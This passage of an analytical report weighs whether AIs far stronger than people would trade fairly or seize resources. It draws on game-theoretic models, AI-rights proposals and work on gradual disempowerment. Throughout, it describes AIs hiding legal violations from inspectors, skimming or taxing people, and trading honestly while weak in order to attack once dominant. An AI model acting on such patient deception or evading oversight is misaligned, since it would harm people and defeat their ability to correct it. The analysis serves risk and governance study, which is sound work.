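Forethought is fairly unsure whether such agreements could survive. The side that pulls ahead has a strong reason to break its promise, and threats to its reputation will matter little if it can take everything. One suggestion is for both sides to grow at the same pace, so that each could always punish small violations by the other. Forethought compares this with nuclear arms treaties, which relied on satellites and inspections. Another suggestion is to build an independent force to enforce the terms, run by AI systems that both sides have designed and checked. Both suggestions work best between rough equals, and people who waited until an AI was much stronger than they were would have little to retaliate with.

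People might also promise too much too early, giving up claims before they understand what those claims are worth, and then be unable to earn them back because their labour is worth nothing. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, letting a later and wiser judge cancel agreements that were foolish from the start, or stopping anyone from staking more than, say, 10 percent of their future claims. The cap seems safest when dealing with a superior AI, since it limits the damage even if the AI is very good at helping people pass the test.

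In trade between people and AI, an early agreement would therefore be most useful if governments made it with AI developers while the developers still needed permits, electricity and legal protection. It would not depend on individual consumers noticing that terms were unfair. It could, for example, commit every developer to pay a fixed share of any very large profits into a public fund. A company that thought a competitor would probably earn those profits would have a selfish reason to accept.

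### Enforcing the rules

Every remedy except voluntary restraint needs someone who can enforce it, and even ordinary factories often ignore the law. Harrison and Scorse report that the share of domestically owned firms in Indonesia that paid production workers the minimum wage fell from about 63 percent in 1990 to less than 40 percent in 1995. Foreign-owned firms complied more often, but about 30 percent of them also paid less than the minimum in 1995.

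Harrison and Scorse explain this with a simple model of an employer that cares only about profit. Let µ be the chance that inspectors catch it, F the fine, and S what it saves by underpaying. If it also has to pay the legal wage when caught, it will break the law whenever

(1 − µ) × S > µ × F

In Hire, a firm that ignored a minimum wage of $51 would save $48 an hour. If inspectors caught one violation in ten, a fine of more than $432 for each hour of underpaid work would deter it. If a superior AI could hide its violations so well that inspectors caught only one in a thousand, the fine would have to be almost $48,000 an hour.

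The AI might not need to break the law to get around the $2,000 limit on Cure. To set the limit, a government has to know what the research cost and how often such projects fail, and the AI may be the only one that knows. It could also comply with the limit and ask each patient for something else, such as the right to use her medical records. Human firms do similar things, but their regulators can hire people who are about as clever as the people they regulate. To keep up with a superior AI, a government would need advice from other AIs, and would have to trust that they were not working with the one it was regulating.

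A government's power to enforce its rules depends largely on whether people own the AI. If they do, the government can fine the owners, seize their shares or send them to prison, and the problem is a harder version of regulating a large company. If the AI owns itself, can copy itself abroad and supplies most of the government's revenue, the government may have no penalty it could afford to impose. A public fund with a 30 percent share in such an AI would then receive dividends only as long as the AI chose to pay them.

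## Whether a stronger AI would keep trading when it could take

An AI that could ignore a government's fines could probably ignore its property laws too. It would then have no obvious need to trade for people's land, labour or savings, because it could take them. Cure, Hire and the valley all assume that the AI would rather pay than take.

David Hume thought that a sufficiently strong party would not owe the weak any payment. In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 enquiry into morals, he imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people. The creatures would have to give up whatever people wanted, and would keep their possessions only by permission. The philosopher Annette Baier notes in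 *Hume on Resentment* that Hume describes this arrangement in social terms, such as command and obedience, while denying that it is a society, on the grounds that society requires some degree of equality.

Hume reasoned that justice exists because it is useful. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would need property, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever will save them. He thought rules protecting creatures who could not resist would be equally useless to the people in control.

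On Hume's view, if people were the weaker species, a superior AI would owe the patient in Cure some kindness but wouldn't have to charge her any particular price. Kindness might not protect her much. Hume observed that Europeans, tempted to see Native Americans as a weaker species, had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial, and many people would say that robbing someone is unjust even if she can't hit back. But even if Hume was wrong about what the strong owe the weak, he may have been right that the strong often have no selfish reason to hold back.

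### Fair terms from self-interest

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive fair terms from self-interest. He argued that when people each directly pursue their own advantage, the result is often worse for all of them than some alternative. Rational people would therefore agree to limits on what they do, and morality consists of those limits. They would choose the agreement that keeps the largest concession as small as possible. A party's concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up. In the earlier example of an AI sharing $100 with a person who owns $10, this rule gives her about $36, slightly more than the $34 she gets under Nash's rule.

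Gauthier also limited what the parties could bring to the bargain. His proviso, quoted in *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990), forbids worsening someone's situation unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. The baseline is how that person would have fared in one's absence. Taking a neighbour's harvest worsens his situation, but declining to sell him medicine only fails to improve it, which the proviso allows. The AI firm in the valley probably violates the proviso, since each household has $50 a day instead of the $60 it would have had if the firm had never come.

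However, Gauthier's theory gives an AI a reason to obey these rules only if it benefits from people's cooperation. Critics object that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer, such as a severely disabled person who cannot work. If superior AIs did not need people, such a morality could leave nearly everyone unprotected, rather than the minority it would leave out in a society of humans.

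### When people can punish theft

An AI's restraint would then depend on what it stood to lose by taking instead of trading. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, examines this with a model of four situations. The AI in the model wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Paperclips require zinc, which people own, and the AI can either buy it at the market price or steal it.

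In the first situation, the AI can steal but cannot stop people from punishing it. A government could fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI does best by stealing without being punished, next best by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished. So it trades if it expects people to punish theft, and it expects this only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. For example, the threat is credible if people would lose 60 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, but not if punishing it required shutting down a power grid and losing 80.

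Thompson accepts that people might reasonably tolerate some theft by AIs, as they tolerate some human crime. But he treats the amount stolen as fixed. If punishment cost 20, an AI that could choose the amount might steal 19 at a time, and people who weighed each theft separately would never punish it. They would do better to commit to punishing every theft, just as courts try a burglar even when the trial costs more than he took.

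### Skimming and taxing

In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. People can move some of their production to a rival if the local AI steals everything, so the AI has a reason to skim, taking little enough that people stay. In the third situation, people have nowhere to go, because there is only one dominant AI or because the AIs collude. Even so, an AI that expects to stay in charge gains from people's future output, so it may prefer to tax them, leaving enough that they still have a reason to produce. This argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats.

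The AI holds back in either situation if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If the AI steals everything, it gets S in the first period and only s in each later period, because people have left or have less reason to produce. If it skims or taxes instead, it gets T in every period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, 100 units next period are worth 90 units now.

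The AI does at least as well by continuing to trade if skimming or taxing forever is worth as much as stealing everything now. Skimming or taxing forever is worth T / (1 − δ), where T is the AI's income each period and δ is the value it places on the next period relative to the current one. Stealing everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ), where S is the immediate gain and s is the AI's income in each later period. If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI must value the next period at least two-thirds as much as the current one.

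| Discount factor δ | Value of skimming or taxing | Value of stealing everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 80 | 110 | Steals everything |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | Is indifferent |
| 9/10 | 400 | 190 | Skims or taxes |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. If a period lasted ten years, a δ of two-thirds would mean discounting the future by only about 4 percent a year, which a very long-lived AI might well do. But an AI with a long future may want resources early. If it could double its resources every period by investing them, 100 units now would be worth as much to it as 200 units next period. Its δ would be one half and it would steal everything, so it might be most dangerous while it was growing fastest.

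The condition also depends on how much the AI needs people. If it could run the mines with robots after seizing them, and get 35 a period instead of 10, δ would have to be at least 0.92. If it could get 40 or more, it would have no reason to keep trading, however patient it was.

The AI never trades in either situation. Thompson assumes that buying zinc gains it less than skimming or taxing, and that people get nothing in return for what it takes. In his model, people's payoffs are negative in both cases. Like someone whose mugger takes only $40 of the $100 in his wallet, they are better off than if the AI took everything but worse off than if it had left them alone, so this isn't mutually advantageous exploitation.

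An AI that taxes people might bind itself to a fixed tax rate or a maximum share, because people produce more when they can count on keeping some of what they make. Hume similarly thought human property laws should let people keep what they make, to encourage hard work. This reasoning casts doubt on his claim that property rules would be useless to anyone ruling much weaker creatures, at least if the rulers wanted them to work hard. But such rules would benefit the creatures only as long as their work was valuable to the rulers.

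Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people and planned far ahead would give them food, education and health care if this increased what it could extract from them, and avoid torturing them if torture reduced their output. That would make gratuitous cruelty less likely, but an AI could count as restrained in the model and still keep people as slaves.

### Payment in advance

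In the fourth situation, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It therefore gains nothing from what they produce later. It will steal any large amount of zinc they produce, so they produce only what they need to survive. An AI that wants more has to pay them before they produce it. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

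The AI pays in advance if

β ≥ I / E

E is what the AI gains from the trade, I is what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is the discount factor for the time it waits for the zinc. If E = 40 and I = 30, the AI trades only if β is at least 0.75. If it is less patient than this, it leaves people alone at subsistence.

People don't need to organise a strike for this to work, because nobody wants to make goods that an AI will steal. Thompson's payoffs don't quite fit his claim that people's position gets worse from each situation to the next. If the AI pays in advance, people do as well as in the first situation and better than when it skims or taxes.

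Payment in advance works only if the AI is patient and pays with something it cannot take back, such as a vaccination rather than gold. The AI must also be unable to force people to work.

Even then, people may not get a good price. Thompson assumes the market price, but an AI that knew people would otherwise live at subsistence might offer them only slightly more than subsistence. The trade would then resemble Hire, except that people would lack a better alternative because of the AI, since they produce so little only because it would steal the rest. On Ferguson's account of coercion, their consent would probably be invalid, because the AI's bargaining power comes from a credible threat to steal.

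Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He also considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

### Legal rights for AIs

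Thompson asks what an AI would do if it could steal. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, ask how the law could give both sides better reasons to keep the peace. Today, companies own their AIs and may delete or retrain any whose goals differ from their own. A capable AI with such goals would have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike before it did. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

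| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had in peace.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising not to delete AIs would solve this. People would give something up by keeping the promise and get nothing directly in return, so AIs might not trust them to keep it. The promise might also fail to change anyone's incentives. Suppose controlling an obedient AI would be worth 3,999 to people. They would have to give up at least 1,000 of this to make obeying as attractive to the AI as fighting, so they would keep at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but an AI that expected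 this would attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. With contract rights, an AI could sell a vaccine for computing time and expect the buyer to pay. Property rights would stop others from seizing the payment, and the right to sue would make it harder for others to get good terms by threatening to destroy the AI. Courts could not enforce an agreement not to go to war, because the winner of a war might destroy them, but they could enforce millions of small contracts, which would make peace more valuable to both sides. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could win by a surprise attack.

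This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each trade is worth 1 percent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade is worth more than a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. An AI that made thousands of trades a day could easily meet this condition, but one that traded once a year almost certainly could not.

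Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a randomised trial found that Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are only weak evidence of how an AI far more capable than its human trading partners would behave.

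Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 percent from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99 percent chance of winning, it could expect 79.2 percent from war and people could expect 0.8 percent. Both sides would still gain from peace, but people's share could be anywhere from 0.8 to 20.8 percent.

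### Limits of the proposal

Salib and Goldstein designed these rights for AIs of moderate power, a broad category that includes many AIs more capable than people. An AI fits this category if a war would expose it to risk or losses, or if it would lose something by not trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from them.

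Salib and Goldstein also admit that the value of people's property might not prevent conflict for long. Once an AI had bought whatever it valued more than people did, it would keep trading with them only if it wanted their work. Whether it did might depend on which resource was scarcest. People can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI short of chips could benefit from paying them to maintain its servers. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy might do better by seizing the power supply. They suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make conflict less likely.

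An AI could also use its rights to become stronger. It might trade peacefully for years, invest what it earned, and attack once people had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is worth taking because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. Someone who thought people could control such an AI, or train it not to want a fight, would have much less reason to accept the risk.

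To reduce the danger, they would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves, or a general right to privacy. AIs might have to report how they used their computing power, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose. People might also prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would probably hurt AIs more than people.

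The proposal would also cost people the income from owning AIs, on which Tabarrok's optimism depends. That might be worthwhile if people were going to lose control of the AIs anyway, but it would be expensive if they could have kept control.

### What horses could not keep

Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to explain why an AI might keep buying human work even if it were better at everything. But the less productive side gets paid for its work only if it can keep what it owns and refuse to work for nothing.

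The cook who trades five of her eight meals a day for designs is slightly better off than she would be alone. If the AI could give her orders, it would still have her cook eight meals, because that is the most efficient use of her time. It could then take five of them and keep all 50 designs it made in the time she saved it. Total output would be the same as with trade, but she would have three meals and no designs, which is worse than if she had never met the AI.

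Horses were in a similar position. A farm horse did not own the pasture or its own labour, and it could not leave for a farmer who fed it better. Its owner gave it enough to keep it productive, similar to how Thompson's taxing AI would treat people. When engines took over its work, it had no land or savings to live on.

People would start with advantages that horses never had. They own land and companies, they can refuse to work, and their laws protect them. An AI that obeyed those laws would have to buy what it wanted, so the comparison with horses does not rule out trade between people and AI. The comparison does show that comparative advantage cannot explain why an AI would respect people's property, because the argument from comparative advantage assumes that it would. The explanation has to be something else, such as the threat of punishment, competition from other AIs, or the AI's own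 values.

### When restraint is mutually advantageous

If an AI could take everything but chooses not to, people may still be worse off than they would be without it. Suppose a town produces 100 units a day on its own and the AI takes 40. The town keeps 60, which is much better than nothing but 40 fewer than it would have without the AI.

The AI might instead provide machines that raise the town's output to 200, and take 80. The town would then have 120 units, so both sides would be better off than without contact. But this is a trade only if the town can turn down the machines and keep its original 100 units. Otherwise, the 80 units are a tax that the AI sets and could later raise to 150. If the town could refuse, it would not accept a deal that left it with less than 100. The two sides could then bargain over the extra 100 units, and the standards for a fair share would apply to the result.

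Trade can therefore be mutually advantageous in two of Thompson's situations, when people can punish theft and when the AI pays them in advance. The trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for could qualify too, as long as people could refuse particular offers without provoking an attack. If they agreed to a price only because refusing would start a war, they would be paying tribute.

These models leave out AIs that care about people or their rights. An AI that valued human welfare might take the town's 100 units, use them better than the town could, and give back 120. This would be the gentle treatment that Hume described. The town would be richer, but it would hold the 120 units only with the AI's permission. An AI that respected property would ask the town before taking anything, and would accept a refusal even if it could safely ignore one.

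## Whether economic dominance built on beneficial trades is benign

Suppose the AIs do respect property, threaten nobody, and accept it when a person turns down an offer. They still become far richer than people, because they work better and invest more cleverly. Someone who thinks the result would be benign could argue like this:

1. People and AIs begin with holdings they are entitled to.
2. Every trade between them is voluntary and honest, and leaves both sides better off than no trade would.
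3. Whatever arises from just holdings by just steps is itself just, and voluntary, honest trades are just steps.
4. AIs become dominant only by making such trades and investing the proceeds.
5. Therefore their dominance is just, and it leaves people better off.

Someone who thinks the $3 wage in Hire is unfair will already object to economic dominance built on such trades. But even if AIs also paid fair prices, so that nobody could complain about any single trade, it would still be unclear whether their dominance was benign.

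### Nozick on just steps

The idea that just steps preserve justice comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the book defends a state that only protects people's rights and does not redistribute income. Nozick's principle, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a distribution is just if it comes about through just original acquisition and a series of just transfers, and that a transfer is just only if both parties enter it voluntarily, without fraud or theft.

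Nozick's example is the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. Nozick lets readers start with whatever distribution they think is just, such as equal shares. Chamberlain then gets 25 cents from every ticket, a million people come to see him, and he ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick argues that if people were entitled to their money, they were entitled to give some of it to Chamberlain, and that third parties can't complain because they still have what they had before. The same reasoning would cover an AI that sold Cure to ten million willing patients.

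According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Nozick judges a distribution entirely by its history, yet wrote almost nothing about what just acquisition requires. He also thought past injustices should be rectified. His argument therefore can't show that AI wealth is just until someone settles questions such as whether a developer may train an AI on people's work without paying them.

Nozick also limited what people may acquire. Following Locke, he held that nobody may claim an unowned thing if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. He extended this proviso to purchases. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), a philosophy blog post, notes that he denied that one person may buy all the drinkable water in the world. He also held that if all but one of the water-holes in a desert dry up, the owner of the remaining one may not charge thirsty people an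 exorbitant price.

The proviso would stop an AI from buying up all the farmland and starving everyone else. It would not affect the price of Cure, because Nozick thought that a researcher who invents a drug may sell it on whatever terms he likes. The drug would not exist without him, so he takes nothing from the patients. The proviso also uses a low baseline, a world in which nobody had ever owned anything. People who depended on AIs for everything could still be better off than in that world, and then they would have no complaint under the proviso. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) makes a similar objection to Nozick's case for the minimal state, arguing that he should have compared that state with the status quo.

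### Cohen on the power that trades create

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), the philosopher G. A. Cohen set out to refute Nozick's argument as an argument against socialism. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* quotes Cohen as saying that one reason to limit how much a person may own, however he came to own it, is to stop him from gaining "an unacceptable amount of power over others".

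Cohen also doubts that the fans agree to as much as Nozick thinks. A fan who will pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain may not want him to have a million people's quarters. She may never have thought about that outcome, or she may care more about equality than about basketball but see no point in staying home while everyone else goes. Cohen suggests that a democratically approved tax could let such people enjoy the game and still keep differences in wealth within limits they accept.

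People who stay at home are affected too. They have as much money as before, but what they can do with it depends partly on how much other people have. A family with $300,000 can buy a house if its rivals at the auction have $200,000 each, but not if one of them has $10 million. Cohen therefore thinks that third parties, including people not yet born, may have an interest in preventing a trade between two willing adults.

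This last argument could rule out too much, because almost anything people do changes what others can do with their money. If a neighbour trains as a dentist, the other dentists in town may earn less, but they have no right to stop her. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, defend Nozick's argument against a related objection by the philosopher Gordon Barnes, who thinks it fails because Nozick neglected the practical effects of exchanges on others. Cohen can reply that he objects only to an unacceptable amount of power. He then needs to say how much is unacceptable, which is harder for Chamberlain, whose $250,000 gives him little control over a million fans, than for an AI that owns nearly everything.

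Cohen's argument also shows how someone can accept that each trade is just and still object to the outcome. The grandchildren of the patients who bought Cure may have to live under the AI's power even though they bought nothing themselves.

### Fifty years of unequal growth

Suppose people own 99 units of wealth and AIs own 1. Through trade and investment, people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the AIs' wealth by 30 percent.

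| Year | People own | AIs own | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 161 | 14 | 92% |
| 22 | 290 | 321 | 47% |
| 30 | 428 | 2,620 | 14% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 497,929 | 0.2% |

The two sides have equal wealth after ln(99) / ln(1.30/1.05) years, or about 22. By then people are nearly three times as rich as at the start. After 50 years they are over eleven times as rich but own only about 0.2 percent of total wealth, even though their wealth has grown every year and nobody has stolen from them.

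Nobody knows whether any fortune could grow by 30 percent a year for 50 years. But the AIs' small starting share does little to protect people. If the AIs started with a hundredth of a unit instead of one unit, they would need only about 22 more years to catch up. The difference in growth rates matters far more. If people's wealth grew by 25 percent a year, the AIs would need about 117 years to catch up from one unit.

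A small injustice at the start would also grow. If the AIs had obtained half of their original unit by using people's work without permission, half of their fortune after 50 years would have come from that half unit, and that share would be worth more than 200 times everything people owned. Nozick's principles seem to call for some rectification, but it is unclear whether the AIs should return the original half unit or everything they made from it.

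The example also leaves open how people divide their 1,135 units among themselves. The average gain could be elevenfold even if one family owned nearly all of the units.

### What could be wrong in a richer world

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people stay rich in absolute terms but lose influence over the economy. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI removes that need, the deliberate steering also weakens, because strikes, boycotts and protests matter less. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, because firms and governments that use less human labour outcompete those that use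 more.

In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The growth example could turn out this way if the amount of land is fixed and people and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on it. After 50 years, the price of land would have risen about 5,000-fold and people's wealth elevenfold. People could afford only 0.2 percent of the land, although they could buy far more of anything that AIs can mass-produce. But if AIs cared much less about land, and the fraction of their wealth they spent on it were a thousandth of the fraction people spent, people would still have about 70 percent of the land.

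People who kept their land would profit from such a price rise. One unit of land would be worth about 5,000 units, more than everything people own in the example. So if land does become that expensive, people must have sold nearly all their land early on to have only 1,135 units. They might regret those sales even if each was at a fair price.

Political influence could shift in the same way. In year 50, people earn about 57 units and AIs about 149,000, so a government that taxed all income at the same rate would get only about 1/2,600 of its revenue from people. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Automated police and soldiers would also make the government less dependent on people who might refuse its orders. A country can resist these pressures. Norway has stayed democratic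 despite its oil, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

AIs could also spend money on politics directly. If they spent a thousandth of their wealth this way, that would equal 44 percent of everything people owned. A law could forbid this, but politicians might still depend on AIs to draft new laws and explain existing ones.

Wealth figures show dependence less clearly. Suppose a household that could produce 1 unit a year without AI gets 11 by trading, so it gains 10. Over the decades, farms that people can operate shut down, and young people stop learning skills that AIs will soon have. Kulveit and colleagues call this last change anticipatory disinvestment, and point out that it can begin before the AIs can do the work well. If the household still gets 11 units but could now produce only 0.2 on its own, its gain from trade rises to 10.8. By the usual measure, trade benefits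 the household more, even though its income hasn't changed and it can no longer manage without the AIs.

Even the claim that people benefit by their own standards is less reassuring if AIs produce most of the culture that shapes what people want. An AI could show a landowner many stories about the pleasures of renting until she was eager to sell, then buy her land in a trade she sincerely welcomed.

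Finally, people may notice the problem too late. To keep the shares of wealth constant, they would have to take five sixths of what AIs earn each year, which would reduce the AIs' growth from 30 to 5 percent. In year 10, that means taking about 3.4 units from AIs that own 8 percent of the wealth, but people are then 63 percent richer than at the start and have little reason to worry. In year 50, it means taking about 124,000 units from AIs that own 99.8 percent of the wealth and take less than three days to earn as much as people own.

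### Whether law and trade can protect the weaker side

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett suggested in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The industrial revolution made the aristocracy less powerful, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AIs might likewise prosper without making people poorer. They might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, in which case their prosperity would itself be good.

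Another commenter asked what people could still sell to AIs that were better at almost everything. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retirees do. When asked what would make AIs obey the law, he replied that every individual today is extremely weak compared with the rest of society. Others could easily take an individual's belongings, he said, yet individuals don't live in constant fear, because everyone supports laws that protect them.

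This comparison is reassuring only if AIs need laws that also protect people. The people who support an individual's rights are about as vulnerable as she is, so each of them wants a general rule against theft. AIs could strictly ban theft from one another without banning theft from people, much as European colonists respected one another's property while seizing land from Native Americans.

Barnett makes another argument that partly answers this. AIs would also become obsolete as newer models replaced them, so they would have a reason not to establish a custom of robbing whoever had fallen behind. This reason could be strong for an AI that expected to live off its savings once it was obsolete, but it would be weak for an AI that could keep upgrading itself or was confident it could distinguish obsolete AIs from people.

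Another participant in the discussion asked whether AIs would eventually own everything if they earned a higher return on their capital than people did, as in the growth example. The best answer is from Tom Davidson, who finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would still own capital after their wages disappeared, he argues, and superhuman AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital.

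If Davidson is right, the gap between 5 and 30 percent might never appear. AIs would take 117 years to catch up with people who earned 30 percent on their wealth and spent 5 percent of it each year. But he assumes the AIs don't sabotage people's investments, and he says only a small fraction of people would own much capital. An AI that owned itself could also reinvest nearly everything it earned, while people have to spend some of their earnings on food.

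Kulveit replied that living on capital would make people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce their property rights or tax AI companies for them. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A defender of the paper answered that wages limit how much anyone can lose. A worker who loses her savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems right, and it also applies to Barnett's retirees. If people were eleven times richer but had no wages, they could be more comfortable than people are today and less able to recover from a single theft or bad law.

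Kulveit also warned that someone can formally control money but have little say over it, as the British king does with the taxes that officials collect in his name. Other commenters objected to using monarchy as an example of losing power without a fight. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew this. The objection also counts against Barnett's example, since some aristocracies lost their power in violent revolutions. But it may offer people some hope, because if groups seldom lose power without a struggle, people might resist while they still owned most of the world.

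*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios such as those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. In the growth example, people still own most of the wealth in year 15. If millions of them lost their jobs that year, they might vote to stop building data centres, and the table would be wrong from year 15 onwards.

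### The fall in the American labour share

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of the economy for signs of disempowerment, and in the United States it has been falling. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), wages and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total of pay, profits and other earnings in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of this income.

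A narrower measure of the labor share, for nonfarm businesses, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 55.3 percent at the start of 2025, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), and between 60 and 66 percent for much of the period after the Second World War.

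Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. The Federal Reserve's Barr dated its start to 2001 in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows a share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), Audoly, Guerin and colleagues compared the drop since the pandemic with earlier ones and found that the share had moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity within the economy had contributed about as much.

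Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, gives a similar account in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). He thinks the productivity gains behind the fall in workers' share came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, since the companies building it have made large profits, but the national figures can't separate its effects from those of the other causes. Daco also sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50 percent.

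Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If total income grows by 5 percent and labour's share falls from 50 to 49 percent, workers as a group still earn 2.9 percent more. However, Daco estimated that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation in the second quarter of 2026. Shareholders also don't receive all of the income that goes to others besides workers. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026) points out that part of the growth in this other income went to the government.

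The figures are also poor evidence of whether people are losing ground to AIs, because the profits still belong to people, pension funds and other human institutions. They measure a shift in income from workers to owners. The labour share could be close to zero in a country where a few families owned all the AIs and the AIs owned nothing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. Even that measure would leave out some important things, such as how many decisions people leave to AIs that manage their money.

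The American figures make one part of the growth example more believable. Labour's share on the narrower measure has fallen by more than ten percentage points since 1960, mostly through lawful business, and no single year's change was large enough to force a political decision.

### Lawful dominance and dominance by force

An AI that became dominant by fair trade would owe nobody restitution, whereas the victims of an AI that won a decisive strategic advantage by force could demand their property back. Fair trade would also have given the AI's trading partners decades of cures and cheap goods. Anyone who had to live through one of these two histories should therefore prefer the lawful one.

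The lawful history might also leave power more divided than a successful war, which is more likely to produce a single winner. AIs could collectively dominate the economy while a million of them competed with one another and none could control the world. People could then buy from one AI if another mistreated them. But competition may not last, since the AIs could merge or one could outgrow the rest, and Nozick's principle allows either as long as the proviso holds.

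| | Dominance through trade | Dominance by force |
|---|---|---|
| How people fared on the way | Richer than at the start | Robbed, and perhaps killed |
| What people could demand for the past | Little, if every trade was fair | Restitution |
| Who holds the power | One AI or many | Probably one AI or alliance |
| What limits the power at first | Laws and courts that still work | Whatever the winner accepts |
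| What a single dominant AI could do next | Almost anything, if it can ignore the law | Almost anything |

The two histories differ least in the last row. The definition of a decisive strategic advantage doesn't include how the holder got its lead. If one AI owned 99.8 percent of the world's wealth and ran the power stations, the factories and the police, it could quickly take the rest, whether it had bought those things or seized them. Vrousalis's worry about domination applies in both cases.

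A peaceful history provides some evidence about what the AI will do. Suppose that a third of possible AIs would always obey the law, a third would obey it only while they benefited from doing so, and a third would attack at the first opportunity. Fifty years of honest trade rule out the last kind, so the chance that the AI will always obey the law rises from a third to a half. But the same record doesn't distinguish an honest AI from one that is waiting, because both would have traded honestly while they were weak. In Thompson's model, a patient AI has a reason to wait in this way.

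People would learn more by watching how an AI behaved when it could safely profit from breaking a rule. They could do this early on, when a mistake would do them little harm and they could still take away what the AI had gained. Once an AI owns nearly everything, the only such test left is to let it keep its power and see what it does.
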